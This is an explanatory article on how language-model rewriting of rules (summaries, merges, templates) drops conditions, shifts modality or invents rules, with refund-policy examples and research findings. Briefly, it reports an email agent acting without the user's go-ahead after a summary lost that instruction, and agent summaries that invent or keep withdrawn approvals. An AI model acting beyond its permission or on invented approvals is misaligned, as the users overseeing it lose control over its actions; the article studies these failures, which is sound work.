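# Information Loss When Language Models Summarize, Merge or Normalize Behavioral Specifications

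## What a rule contains and how rewriting can change it

A behavioral specification is a text that states what a person, program or AI system must, may and must not do, and under what conditions. It can be a single line, such as the requirement in *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) that a program without an optional feature be prepared to work with programs that have it. A store's refund policy is also a behavioral specification, as is an instruction typed to an AI agent (a language model that takes actions with software tools). In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told an email agent "don't act until I tell you to". The agent broke this instruction in some runs after a summary had dropped it.

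Language models now shorten such texts, combine them and convert them to standard forms. The aim is usually to make the material simpler and more consistent "without losing the underlying intent". *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) uses that phrase to describe much of the work of writing the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. A rewrite can lose that intent and still read smoothly, because two rules often differ by only a few words.

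Two rules from an online store show how. The "agents" in them are customer-service workers, human or AI.

- **Rule 1:** "Agents may refund an order without approval if it cost at most $100 and was delivered within 30 days, unless it was final sale."
- **Rule 2:** "Agents must refund any order an EU customer returns within 14 days."

In this example, the store's managers chose Rule 1 themselves, and any refund outside both rules needs a manager's approval. Rule 2 is a shortened form of a right in EU law, which the European Union's *Returns* page explains for consumers.

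### The parts of a rule

| Part | What it settles | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whom the rule binds | Agents | Agents |
| Modality | The rule's force | May | Must |
| Action | What the subject does | Refund an order without approval | Refund an order |
| Conditions | When the rule applies | Cost at most $100; delivery within 30 days | EU customer; return within 14 days |
| Exceptions | When it does not apply although its conditions are met | Final sale | None |
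| Scope | Over what places and period it holds | Unstated; presumably the whole store until the policy changes | The same |
| Priority | Which rule wins in a conflict | Unstated | Unstated |
| Source | Who issued it | The store's managers | EU law, through the store's policy |

Most of the elements in the table appear in the chapter *The Analysis of Norms*, where the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright divided a prescription into its character (ought, may or must not), content, condition of application, authority, subject and occasion. The table also separates exceptions from conditions, and it adds priority because a specification usually contains many rules, which can conflict.

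Von Wright also explained why a lost condition is hard to recover. An order to shut a window applies when the window is open, which anyone can work out from the order itself. An order to shut the window if it starts raining has a further condition, which nobody could work out from "shut the window" alone. The $100 limit in Rule 1 is a condition of this second kind, so once a rewrite drops it, readers can't tell from the remaining sentence that there was a limit.

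*IG Parser* (2025), which presents software for encoding laws and policies piece by piece, distinguishes activation conditions, which determine when a statement applies, from execution constraints, which qualify how the subject carries out the action. The words "without approval" are an execution constraint. If rewriting removes them, agents still know which orders Rule 1 covers but no longer know whether to ask a manager first.

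Conditions also have a logical structure. *From Statute to Control Flow* (2026) proposes turning statutes into structured data, with the conditions of each provision stored as a tree whose branches join with "and" or "or". It ties each item to the exact words it came from and has separate tags for several kinds of item, including time limits, thresholds and exclusions. In that form, Rule 1 applies when the order cost at most $100 *and* arrived within 30 days *and* was not final sale.

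Modal verbs need care in rewriting because they determine how binding a rule is. In Bradner's definitions for internet standards, "must" marks an absolute requirement and "may" an optional item, while "should" allows departures for valid reasons, provided the reader has understood and weighed the consequences. Most company policies don't define these words. *The Deontic Gap* (2026) points out that "should", "must" and "have to" differ in force and in the authority they invoke. It reports that AI-generated text uses "should" and "have to" less often than human writing does, but uses "must", "need to" and "cannot" at least as often. These frequencies don't prove that a model will turn a given "should" into a "must", but they are a reason to check.

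Exceptions and priorities are often stated separately from the rules they limit. The software in *A decision-support system applied to Law* (2026) therefore first applies every ordinary rule whose premises fit the facts, then applies the exception and priority rules, which remove any decision that another rule supersedes. A summary of only the ordinary rules will look complete even though it omits the rules that limit them.

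The refund rules also need a priority. Suppose an EU customer returns a final-sale order on day ten. Rule 1 gives the agent no authority to refund it without approval, and Rule 2 requires the refund. Rule 2 takes priority because a store's policy cannot override the law, but the wording of the two rules does not show this. OpenAI's Model Spec includes this kind of ranking. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, authority runs from root through system, developer and user down to guideline, and users can override a default on tone but not a root-level safety rule. A summary that keeps each rule's wording but omits its level can make a default look like a fixed boundary.

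### How rewriting changes a rule

Summarizing shortens a text by leaving some of it out. Merging combines rules from several places into one text, usually to remove repetition. Normalizing rewrites rules into a standard form, such as a sentence template, a list of single statements or a logical formula. A writer is more likely to drop exceptions if the template has no slot for them.

Much rewording is harmless. *Text2NGAC* (2026) extracts access-control rules from ordinary prose, and its reviewers judged whether the extracted rules still matched the originals. They accepted synonyms for an operation and different names for the same person or resource. They rejected a change from allowing to denying, a different actor or resource, and any missing or extra rule.

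There are five kinds of harmful change. Omission, conflation and invention describe how the text changed, while strengthening and weakening describe the effect on behavior, so a single edit can be both an omission and a weakening.

**Omission** occurs when a rewrite leaves out content from the source. For example, Rule 1 loses its final-sale exception if it is shortened to "Agents may refund an order without approval if it cost at most $100 and was delivered within 30 days". An agent who reads only this summary will refund a $40 clearance jacket, even though the original rule required a manager to decide.

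That omission is also a **weakening**, because the new rule allows more behaviors than the source. Adding words can also weaken a rule. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), a benchmark of altered legal clauses, includes one in which "must comply" with zoning laws becomes "must make reasonable efforts to comply". The altered clause still contains "must", so a search for missing modal verbs would not detect the change.

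**Strengthening** is the reverse, where the rewrite allows fewer behaviors than the source. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) describes converting legal texts into a notation for rules with exceptions. One early output turned a permission to close a complaint with the consumer's consent into an obligation to close it. The error disappeared with later versions of the prompt.

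*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured a related shift in factual prose. When five language models paraphrased or rewrote single sentences from scientific and medical texts, most were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty of a claim as to lower it. This is only an analogy for rules, because the "may" in "may cause disease" expresses doubt, while the "may" in Rule 1 gives permission.

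**Conflation** combines rules with different conditions, force or sources as if they were one. For example, a model might merge the two refund rules into "Agents may refund orders up to $100 within 30 days, or 14 days for EU customers." This sentence is shorter than the original rules and takes most of its words from them, but it applies Rule 1's "may" and $100 cap to Rule 2, which turns an uncapped duty into a capped permission. If an EU customer returns a $250 coat on day ten, Rule 2 requires the agent to refund it, but the merged sentence does not cover it.

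The merged sentence also drops the final-sale exception and the words "without approval". A $60 order that an EU customer received 20 days ago, which Rule 1 covered, now appears to be too late. The merged sentence is therefore weaker than its sources for some orders and stronger for others, so labeling the whole rewrite "weaker" or "stronger" would hide one of the two changes. A solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can all be true together, can automatically search for orders that the merged sentence and its sources treat differently.

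Summaries of financial reports can go wrong in a similar way. *LOOMSUM* (2026) describes a case in which two systems kept the correct breakdown of a bank's revenue but attached causes from the source to the wrong results, so that loan growth appeared to explain a decline in yield.

**Invention** adds a rule that the source lacks. This strengthens the specification if the rule is a restriction and weakens it if the rule is an approval. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, studied summaries that AI agents write for their own later use. One summary listed a request for approval to publish a draft on an internal wiki, though the task's record allowed publication without approval. Another reported an approval that had since been withdrawn. On fresh tasks, two AI readers confirmed unsupported restrictions in 1.2% of the summaries from one small open-weight model and 2.4% from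 another, and unsupported approvals in 0.1% and 1.3%, respectively. These figures are minimums because the readers saw only summaries that a simpler program had flagged.

### Why the effect of a lost condition depends on modality

Conditions and exceptions both narrow the set of cases in which a rule applies, so removing either one makes the rule apply to more cases. The effect on behavior depends on the rule's modality.

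When a rule is rewritten to cover more cases, agents gain freedom if the rule is a permission and lose it if the rule is a duty. Rule 1, a permission, becomes weaker without its exception because agents can then refund final-sale orders on their own authority. Without the words "an EU customer returns within 14 days", Rule 2 would require agents to refund any order, from anyone, at any time. A prohibition works like a duty because a ban on doing something is a duty to refrain from it, and von Wright treated "ought" and "must not" as interdefinable for this reason. "Agents must not refund gift cards after activation" becomes stricter without its last two words because it then also covers cards that have not been activated.

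Adding a condition has the opposite effects. If a rewrite added a $100 cap to Rule 2 but kept "must", agents would be free to refuse the $250 coat.

Rule 2 shows signs of such editing. EU law gives customers 14 days from delivery to withdraw from an online purchase of goods, but the European Union page lists exceptions, including food that expires quickly, tailor-made suits and software that the customer has unsealed. Rule 2 omits these exceptions, which makes it stricter than the law. For example, it requires agents to refund a tailored suit even though the law would let the store refuse.

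A provision on the same page instead widens the duty by moving the deadline to the next working day if the 14 days end on a non-working day. Rule 2 omits this provision, so it is weaker than the law. A customer whose fourteenth day falls on a Sunday has until Monday under the law but only until Sunday under the store's rule. Alternatives joined by "or" also widen a rule. If agents may refund an order that arrived broken *or* cost under $100, deleting "arrived broken" lets them refund fewer orders. Replacing "or" with "and", a mistake that *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization* lists among those its reviewers look for, shrinks the permission further. It is safer to check whether the lost words narrowed or widened the set of cases before considering the modality.

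Comparing two versions of a permission also requires knowing the default. Rule 1 has an effect only because agents otherwise need approval. In a store where nobody needed approval for anything, deleting the final-sale exception would not change anyone's behavior. Von Wright left open whether "may" means anything beyond the absence of "must not", and a specification that states no default for actions it doesn't mention leaves its readers with the same uncertainty.

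A stronger rule is not necessarily safer. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, which OpenAI (2025) has since replaced, directed the model to obey user and developer instructions except in specific categories that required refusal or a safer answer. Without that exception, the rule would be stronger in the sense used here, since it would allow fewer behaviors, but it would do so by forbidding the model to refuse harmful requests.

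### Faithfulness and coverage

A text entails a statement if the statement must be true whenever the text is. To measure faithfulness, the degree to which the source supports the summary's content, a checker tests whether the source entails each sentence of the summary. To measure coverage, the share of the source's content that appears in the summary, the checker tests whether the summary entails each statement in the source.

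A summary can be completely faithful to its source and still have poor coverage. Consider this version of Rule 1: "Agents may refund some orders without approval. An order over $100 does not qualify, and neither does one delivered more than 30 days ago." Every sentence is true, but an agent handling a $40 final-sale jacket would still get the case wrong because the summary omits the final-sale exception. The earlier summary, which said that agents may refund any order within the two limits, fails a strict entailment test because the jacket is a counterexample. However, a hurried reader comparing it with the source phrase by phrase could easily pass it, since every phrase has a match.

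Conversely, a rewrite can have complete coverage but include an invented rule, for example if it copies both rules in full and adds "Refunds over $50 require a photograph."

*Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured both properties on 150 documents, including news articles, government reports and meeting transcripts. Human annotators checked each summary sentence for factual errors, then checked whether they could infer each of the source's key facts from the summary.

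| Model | Faithfulness (English) | Completeness (English) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.1% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.4% | 52.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86.2% | 54.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 87.0% | 37.1% |

These models date from 2024, so the percentages are no guide to current systems. Gemma 2, in the last row, was more faithful than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro but far less complete than either. A news summary can also leave out half the key facts and still be useful, unlike a refund policy that has lost half its conditions.

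*SAUCE* (2026), an evaluation method for conversation summaries, found a similar split. GPT-4o scored highest on faithfulness and a DeepSeek model on coverage, partly because GPT-4o compressed specific statements into more generic wording. Generic wording is hard to get wrong. For example, "Some refunds need approval" is true of almost any store, but it doesn't help an agent handle a particular order.

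In another *LOOMSUM* case, several methods filled their summaries of an economic report with accurate statements about monetary policy and money markets but missed all four claims about foreign exchange that the reference summary emphasized. Fact-checking the summaries would not have revealed these omissions. A search for omissions has to start from the source because, as *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) explains, an omission, unlike a false statement, leaves no words in the summary to examine.

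Checking every statement by hand is slow, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. Both LLM judges and people make mistakes. When Belem and colleagues asked an LLM judge and human annotators which of two texts sounded more certain, the judge agreed with the human consensus more closely than the average annotator did (a rank correlation of 0.47 against 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement).

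Two further measures apply to single rules. Retention is whether a rule is still present after rewriting. Wang and colleagues used an LLM to judge retention by meaning, so a paraphrase counted. Compliance is whether a system that receives the rewritten text still behaves as the source rule requires. They tested compliance by having a model choose between two responses, only one of which respected the original instruction. A rule can pass one measure and fail the other. An agent whose summary lacks the final-sale exception may still refuse to refund the jacket because the order page carries a "final sale" label, and an agent whose summary includes the exception may overlook it.

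## Finding ambiguity in the source before rewriting it

Rule 1 is ambiguous. An order "delivered within 30 days" could be one that the customer received in the past 30 days, or one that arrived within 30 days of purchase. If a customer buys a lamp on March 1, receives it on March 8 and asks for a refund in June, agents need a manager's approval under the first reading but can refund the lamp themselves under the second. A model that rewrites the condition as "delivered in the past 30 days" therefore chooses one policy over the other, and readers of the new sentence can't tell that the original allowed both.

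Later checks may also miss that the rewriter chose one reading of an ambiguous passage. A reviewer or LLM judge who reads the passage the same way will conclude that it supports every word of the rewrite. Ambiguity is easier to find before a clear new sentence makes one reading seem obvious.

People also choose readings without noticing. In *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification*, Berry, Kamsties and Krieger (2003) use the term "unconscious disambiguation" for when a reader takes the first meaning that comes to mind as the only one. One of their examples is an instruction to shut off pumps if the water level "remains above 100 meters for more than 4 seconds". This could refer to the average level over the four seconds, the median, the root mean square (an average that gives extra weight to high values) or the minimum. The engineers who built the system assumed the minimum and didn't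 realize they had a choice. The tank had large, fast waves, so the level could keep dipping below 100 meters and the pumps could keep running while the water was dangerously high. Berry and colleagues had also assumed the minimum, since the text around the requirement did not mention waves.

They also cite estimates that fixing an error costs about ten times as much during coding as during requirements writing, and about 200 times as much after release.

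### Kinds of ambiguity

Requirements engineers, who work out what a software system should do, usually distinguish four kinds of ambiguity, along with vagueness. The truck example below comes from Berry and colleagues, and the other examples apply their definitions to the store.

| Kind | Source of the problem | Example | Possible readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | A word has several meanings | "Agents must inspect the item and issue the refund." | "And" means "and then", or agents may do the two in any order |
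| Syntactic | The grammar allows several groupings | "Agents may refund orders that arrived late or were damaged and cost under $100." | The $100 limit covers all these orders, or only the damaged ones |
| Semantic | The words and grammar are clear, but the logic is not | "A manager must review all refunds." | One manager reviews them all, or each refund needs some manager |
| Pragmatic | The meaning depends on the context or the reader's knowledge | "The trucks shall treat the roads before they freeze." | Before the roads freeze, or before the trucks do |
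| Vagueness | The rule has borderline cases | "Agents must answer complaints quickly." | An hour is quick and a month is not, but two days could be either |

These kinds overlap. Berry and colleagues, for example, list the grouping of "and" and "or" under both syntactic and semantic ambiguity. The distinctions are still useful because different rewrites require different decisions. A logical formula needs brackets, so writing the rule about late and damaged orders as a formula requires deciding which orders the $100 limit covers. A template with a slot for a deadline requires the writer to replace "quickly" with a number. Even an exact-looking phrase may need a decision. Berry and colleagues discuss a requirement "for up to 12 aircraft", which leaves open whether 12 itself counts.

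General words can look vague but are often harmless. "Cousin" covers both men and women, and a speaker may have no reason to say which. "Agents" in the store's rules covers both human and AI workers, so replacing it with "employees" would remove the AI agents' permission under Rule 1. When looking for ambiguity, a rewriter should therefore leave general words alone unless there is evidence that the author meant something narrower.

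### Ambiguities that readers resolve differently

Berry and colleagues argue that no specification is completely unambiguous, because someone will always understand it differently from someone else. They describe a test in which you ask ten people what a sentence means. The sentence counts as ambiguous if their answers differ, but even if they agree, an eleventh person might read it another way.

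Many ambiguities cause no trouble because everyone picks the same reading. "No one has seen a pig with wings" could mean that nobody has used wings to see a pig, but readers know that wings are not for seeing. Some researchers call an ambiguity *nocuous* if different readers resolve it differently, and *innocuous* if they agree. Whether an ambiguity is nocuous depends on the readers as well as the text. An editor can leave an innocuous ambiguity alone, but choosing one reading of a nocuous one is risky because some readers will have understood the rule differently.

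Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001) warn that customers and developers can disagree about a requirement without being aware of it. Nair and Anish (2026), in *A Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Detecting and Resolving Pragmatic Ambiguities*, give the example of a system that must provide "real-time analytics on server performance". A system administrator, a software engineer and a business manager could all approve this requirement, even though the administrator may expect updates every minute, the engineer every few milliseconds, and the manager every hour or even every day.

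Differences in grammar can have the same effect. Taken strictly, "Agents may only refund orders under $100" means that agents may refund these orders but do nothing else with them. Most people would take it to mean that agents may refund only orders under $100. Berry and colleagues point out that a writer and reader will understand each other if they both use "only" strictly or both use it loosely, but may misunderstand each other if one is strict and the other is loose.

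### How well models find ambiguity

*Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Orchid, a benchmark built from 1,304 short programming tasks. A language model rewrote each task's description in four versions, one with lexical ambiguity, one with syntactic ambiguity, one with semantic ambiguity and one that was vague. Human reviewers checked the rewrites for 328 of the tasks. One description asks for a program that removes "duplicate occurrences" from a list. Given the list 1, 2, 2, 3, the program could return either 1, 2, 3 or 1, 3.

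In the first part of the study, Yang and colleagues had each model write five programs per description without asking questions, then ran the programs on the same tests. On one set of 164 tasks, the share of GPT-4's program pairs that behaved differently rose from 14% for the clear descriptions to 28% for the ambiguous ones. A model can therefore resolve the same ambiguity differently from one run to the next. Comparing repeated runs is an easy way to spot possible ambiguity, but an imperfect one, because programs also differ when one of them has a bug.

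The researchers then asked five models whether each description was ambiguous. Precision, the share of flagged descriptions that really were ambiguous, was near 50% for most of them. A model that flagged everything would have scored the same, because each comparison included as many clear descriptions as ambiguous ones. Claude 3.5 came close to doing that. On one set of semantic ambiguities, it flagged every ambiguous description, and its precision of 50.3% implies that it also flagged about 99% of the clear ones.

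Some of these false alarms may have flagged real ambiguities, because Yang and colleagues removed the input and output examples from the original descriptions, and such examples often resolve ambiguities in the wording.

Models were worse at locating an ambiguity than at detecting one. For 73% of the syntactically ambiguous descriptions in the same set of tasks, Claude 3.5 reported an ambiguity but did not identify its source. In 8% of cases it only identified the right words, and in another 17% it also offered plausible readings or ways to clarify them. For semantic ambiguities, it did both in 61% of cases. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better. Tests of newer models should include clear rules as well as ambiguous ones, because a model that flags every rule would score perfectly on recall alone.

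Nair and Anish used two real American road-system specifications. Two transport experts examined 288 requirements from them and tagged pragmatic ambiguities that the documents did not resolve. After a senior expert settled their disagreements, 76 requirements counted as ambiguous. For each requirement, a language model picked out unclear terms, wrote a question about each term and checked whether the specification answered it. If not, the system searched three collections of Wikipedia pages, from narrow to broad, which represented novice, intermediate and expert readers. It flagged the requirement if the passages from the three collections were too dissimilar.

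GPT-4o-mini, the best of four small models, reached a macro-averaged recall of 0.75. A macro average normally gives equal weight to recall on clear and on ambiguous requirements, so the share of ambiguities the model caught could be higher or lower than three quarters. The test also included only about 30 ambiguous requirements, because the researchers used the others to tune the system.

One of the system's errors shows that comparing readers can miss an ambiguity. A requirement to detect "data submission errors" does not specify which errors. The model generated a question about this, but the passages from the three collections were vague in similar ways, so the system treated them as agreeing and passed the requirement. The system also raised a false alarm about a data format that depended on an outside document. A person with access to that document could have dismissed the alarm at once.

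Training a model to find ambiguity can help a lot. In *ClarifySTL*, Fang, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe a system that converts requirements for machines such as cars into signal temporal logic, a notation for what must happen and when. They had GPT-4o edit thousands of clear requirements to make them ambiguous or vague, then trained one detector for ambiguity and another for vagueness. One edited requirement says that "within the next 30 seconds", if one signal exceeds a limit, another should stay low. The 30 seconds could start now or when the first signal exceeds its limit.

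| Who or what judged the requirements | Accuracy on ambiguity | Accuracy on vagueness |
|---|---|---|
| Five general models, given instructions and examples | 43–55% | 51–68% |
| Three computer science students | 72% | 79% |
| The trained detectors | 93% | 91% |

Each ambiguous requirement had a clear counterpart, so guessing would score about 50% on ambiguity. The general models, which included Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did little better. The detectors had an advantage because they were trained on the same kind of artificial edits used in the test. But they were also 89% to 93% accurate on flawed requirements from the two datasets that supplied the original sentences. Templates and language models had produced most of those sentences, however, so a company's policies could be harder to check. "Vagueness" here means missing details, such as an unstated number or time, rather than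 borderline cases.

When a detector finds a problem, the system asks the user a question, revises the requirement and checks it again. For an ambiguity, it generates several candidate formulas and bases its question on the differences between them. In a test where people experienced with the notation answered the questions, the system produced correct formulas for 92% to 98% of flawed requirements, depending on the dataset and kind of flaw. General models following the same procedure reached 58% to 82%.

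A good answer from the user can still get lost later. In the paper's worked example, the user explains that the 30 seconds start when the first signal exceeds its limit. But the paper's final formula, read by its own definitions, starts the 30 seconds at the beginning of the run.

None of these systems can be used alone to determine what an author meant. *Requirements for Tools for Ambiguity Identification and Measurement* states that ambiguity tools in general can at best show potential ambiguities, and the user has to determine which are real.

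### Unclear principles in AI developers' specifications

Two principles that are clear separately can become unclear when both apply to the same request. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) looked for such cases by generating more than 300,000 requests that force a trade-off between two values. In one, a user wants an exciting story about 14-year-old shoplifters with no moral lesson. Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favored each value, and the spread of these scores measured how much the models disagreed.

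Five of the twelve models came from OpenAI, which trains its models to follow the Model Spec. Zhang and colleagues gave three LLM judges the full Model Spec and asked whether these five models' answers complied with it. They reasoned that if the answers vary widely and none complies, the specification may be flawed, since a clear one should allow at least one of the answers. By majority vote, the judges found no clearly compliant answer for 9.7% of the requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those on which they disagreed least.

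In some of these cases, the rules contradicted each other. If a user asked for information that could be risky but also had legitimate research uses, refusing broke the principle "assume best intentions" and answering fully broke the safety rules.

The judges also disagreed with one another. Any two gave the same verdict on only 68% to 77% of 5,000 answers, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One answer outlined a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, as the user had asked. OpenAI's o3 accepted it because it contained no false statements. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because leaving out well-established theories conflicted with the Model Spec's emphasis on factual accuracy. A summary that shortened that principle to "don't state falsehoods" would rule out Claude's reading, while one that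 said "be factually accurate" would allow both.

In another case, a user asked a model to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in modern slang, and the model declined. Of the models judging the response, Gemini 2.5 Pro approved of the refusal because the Model Spec lets a model push back on requests that go against the user's interests. Claude 4 Sonnet objected because the Model Spec also lets models transform text that users provide. Rewording either passage would not settle the disagreement, because the judges had no rule for which passage takes priority.

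Judges can disagree about a clear rule because one of them made a mistake. Zhang and colleagues checked for this and attributed most of the disagreements to different interpretations. A rule can also be unclear even when everyone agrees on it, because they may all misread it in the same way. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the researchers read the Model Spec as requiring models to present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. If the researchers are right, the models all misread the spec in the same way, much like the engineers who all assumed the minimum water level.

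### Ask the author, keep the wording or record a choice

Asking the author is the best way to learn what a clause means, but it takes time. Berry and colleagues consider it especially effective to compare several readers' interpretations, or to describe one interpretation to the author and ask whether it is right. They recommend this extra work only where a missed ambiguity would do enough harm to justify it. False alarms add to the work. In Nair and Anish's documents, where about a quarter of the requirements were ambiguous, a model that flagged every requirement would raise nearly three pointless questions for every useful one.

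A question is easier to answer when it describes a concrete case. If someone asks the store's managers whether an agent may refund the March lamp in June without approval, they don't need to discuss the grammar of "within 30 days". Their answer can also be kept with the rule as a test case. Sometimes there is nobody to ask, because the requirements engineers have moved on to other projects or, in the case of a will, the author has died.

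Keeping the original wording avoids a wrong guess about its meaning and preserves any ambiguity that was intentional. Berry and colleagues cite researchers who defend some ambiguity early in a project, when a precise rule might settle a trade-off too soon. Negotiators may also choose a loose phrase because they cannot agree on an exact one.

Ambiguity can also matter legally, because courts in common-law countries such as Britain and the United States traditionally interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it. If a store's published return terms are ambiguous, customers may be entitled to the more generous reading, and a rewrite that removes the ambiguity could end that entitlement.

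The drawback is that the next reader faces the same ambiguity and may not notice it. This option is also unavailable when the goal is a single logical formula, which can express only one reading.

**Recording the chosen reading** lets the work continue without hiding the decision. A note on Rule 1 could read: "We read 'within 30 days' as 30 days before the refund request. It could also mean 30 days after purchase. The managers have not confirmed this." When a pattern recurs, one convention can replace many notes. For example, a specification could state that "and" groups words before "or" does, so the $100 limit in the table's syntactic example would cover only damaged orders. The convention works only if both the writer and the readers know it.

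Until someone confirms the choice, agents may be following the wrong rule. Notes also lengthen a text that someone wanted to shorten, so they are likely to be cut in the next round. If a later summary keeps the sentence but drops its note, readers can no longer tell the guess from the original rule.

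## Converting requirements into templates, single statements or formulas

Rules in a standard form are easier to test, compare and trace than rules in free prose, but each form can express only some parts of a rule. A sentence template fixes the order of the clauses, a list of single statements puts each claim on its own line, and a logical formula replaces words with symbols. A model that converts Rule 1 has to express "may", "unless" and "within 30 days" in the new form or leave them out.

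### Sentence templates

Mavin, Wilkinson and colleagues developed EARS, a small set of templates for requirements, at Rolls-Royce while rewriting part of a European safety regulation for aircraft engines. They describe it in *EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax)* (2009). Many companies and universities have since adopted it, according to the IEEE International Requirements Engineering Conference's *EARS18* page (2018).

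An EARS requirement gives any preconditions, then any trigger, the system's name, the word "shall" and what the system must do. The examples below apply the five EARS patterns to software that processes the store's refunds.

| Pattern | Keyword | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubiquitous | None | Always | The refund system shall record every refund. |
| Event-driven | When | After an event | When a customer returns an item, the refund system shall notify an agent. |
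| State-driven | While | As long as a state lasts | While the payment service is offline, the refund system shall queue refunds. |
| Optional feature | Where | Only in systems with that feature | Where the store sells gift cards, the refund system shall record their activation. |
| Unwanted behavior | If, then | After something undesirable | If a refund payment fails, then the refund system shall alert a manager. |

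Rule 1 doesn't fit any of these patterns as written, because it gives agents a permission and the patterns describe what a system must do. One solution is to restate the permission as a requirement on the software: "When an agent requests a refund for an order that cost at most $100, was delivered within 30 days and was not final sale, the refund system shall issue it without a manager's approval." This keeps the permission because agents still choose whether to request the refund.

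The exception has become one more condition, because EARS has no slot for "unless". The new sentence also doesn't cover a request for a final-sale jacket. The store needs a second requirement to state the default that Rule 1 left unstated, such as "If an agent requests any other refund without approval, then the refund system shall block it" (with a further exception for Rule 2).

EARS has no slots for a rule's source, reason or priority either, and it doesn't resolve the ambiguity of "within 30 days". Mavin and colleagues found less ambiguity and vagueness after converting requirements to EARS, but some of both remained.

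Their team, which included the company's expert on the regulation, turned 36 requirements into 47 shorter ones. Some of the published examples changed the rule. One original clause requires engine makers to demonstrate that the engine stays within its operating limits when a fault makes its control system switch to another control mode, another channel or its backup. The EARS version applies when the system "changes operational mode" and doesn't mention faults, so it also covers deliberate changes. Because the rule is a duty, covering more cases strengthens it. The phrase also replaces three kinds of switch with one, which weakens the rule for any reader who doesn't count a change of channel as a change of mode. The new version also drops the requirement that engine makers demonstrate compliance.

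The team consulted specialists and official guidance, so it may have made these changes on purpose. But its evaluation would not have caught accidental changes, because it counted eight kinds of problem in the old and new texts, such as wordiness and duplication, and not differences in meaning between them.

Some material does not fit naturally into a template. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) tried to express the relevant sentences of documents about AI models and datasets in standard forms. EARS fit 37% to 79% of them, depending on the document, and a similar format called Rupp's template fit 41% to 80%. Using a template can also turn a description into a requirement. One document described a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and the EARS version stated that the model "shall be" of that size.

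Language models can now do much of the conversion. In *Evaluating Template- and Model-Guided LLMs for Requirements Specification*, Darif, Benlagote and El Boussaidi (2026) had three models convert 98 avionics requirements, which experts had rewritten as 146 templated ones. GPT-5.4 did best when the prompt included eight worked examples, scoring 0.83 and 0.75 for overall correctness on the two sets of requirements. These scores don't show how often the models dropped a condition, because the evaluation covered splitting and structure as well as content.

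*On Converting Natural Language Requirements into Semi-Formal Templates Using LLMs* (Roßkothen, Fuchß et al., 2026) reports that practitioners rated model conversions about as highly as human ones, especially for shorter requirements. The system converts each requirement separately. Reorganizing a whole document at once appears riskier. The paper cites a study by Okamoto and Kusumoto in which 20% of the requirements checked by hand were not preserved.

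### Single statements

A template usually holds one action, so converting a long requirement often means splitting it. Single statements are also easier to test and to trace to their source.

Whether a requirement can be split safely depends on which parts the writer separates. "Agents must inspect the item and issue the refund" can become two duties, although separating them removes the suggestion that inspection comes first. Conditions joined by "or" also split safely. "Agents may refund an order that arrived broken or cost under $100" can become one permission to refund orders that arrived broken and another to refund orders that cost under $100.

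Putting conditions joined by "and" into separate statements changes the rule. Suppose a model splits Rule 1 into "Agents may refund an order without approval if it cost at most $100" and "Agents may refund an order without approval if it was delivered within 30 days." A $900 order that arrived last week now qualifies under the second statement. The same mistake in a duty would make the duty apply to more cases.

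Ayon, Fahmi and colleagues (2026), in *ReqGenX*, measured what happens to whole documents when models split them and put the pieces into templates. They chose seven software requirements documents from a public collection, with 1,408 sentences in total. They excluded documents with important figures or tables, so their results may understate the losses in such documents. Their procedure has five steps:

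1. **Cleaning.** The researchers convert each document to plain text, remove page numbers and similar clutter, divide it into sections and check the result against the original.
2. **Splitting.** A language model divides each section into single statements, with instructions to keep qualifiers, conditions and limits. An LLM judge then asks for changes, such as rewriting, removing or adding a statement.
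3. **Sorting.** Three models vote on what each statement is, such as a definition, an assumption or a requirement. People review the labels and settle unresolved cases.
4. **Filling templates.** A model puts each statement into a matching template, such as a use case or a quality constraint. It must omit any field that the statement doesn't support. The judge sends poor results back for revision.
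5. **Rebuilding.** For four of the documents, GPT-4o compiles the filled templates into a new requirements document.

The statements produced by splitting were almost always faithful to the source. Their median AlignScore, an automatic measure of how well a source supports a claim, was typically between 0.96 and 0.99 out of 1. For most combinations of model and document, fewer than 3% of the statements lacked support, but in one case 9.2% did.

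Coverage varied much more, from 35.6% to 93.5%. All three models that did the splitting (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS) preserved at least 88.8% of the Puget Sound document, but GPT-4o preserved only 35.6% of the Library document.

The coverage figures are estimates. Ayon and colleagues divided each source into overlapping pairs of sentences and counted a pair as covered if at least one statement had a high enough numerical score for similarity in meaning. A pair could be counted as uncovered even if two statements each preserved one of its sentences, because neither statement alone was similar enough. A statement that dropped a "not" or changed a number might still score high enough for the pair to count as covered.

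The models lost more content when filling the templates. From the source to the filled templates, Claude retained 52.7% to 84.2% of the content, depending on the document, and GPT-OSS retained 39.3% to 63.1%. GPT-4o retained as little as 23.5%. For some documents, most of the loss came at the splitting step, where vague or loosely organized passages were hard to turn into statements that made sense alone. Others, including Puget Sound, split well but lost content when the model tried to fill the templates.

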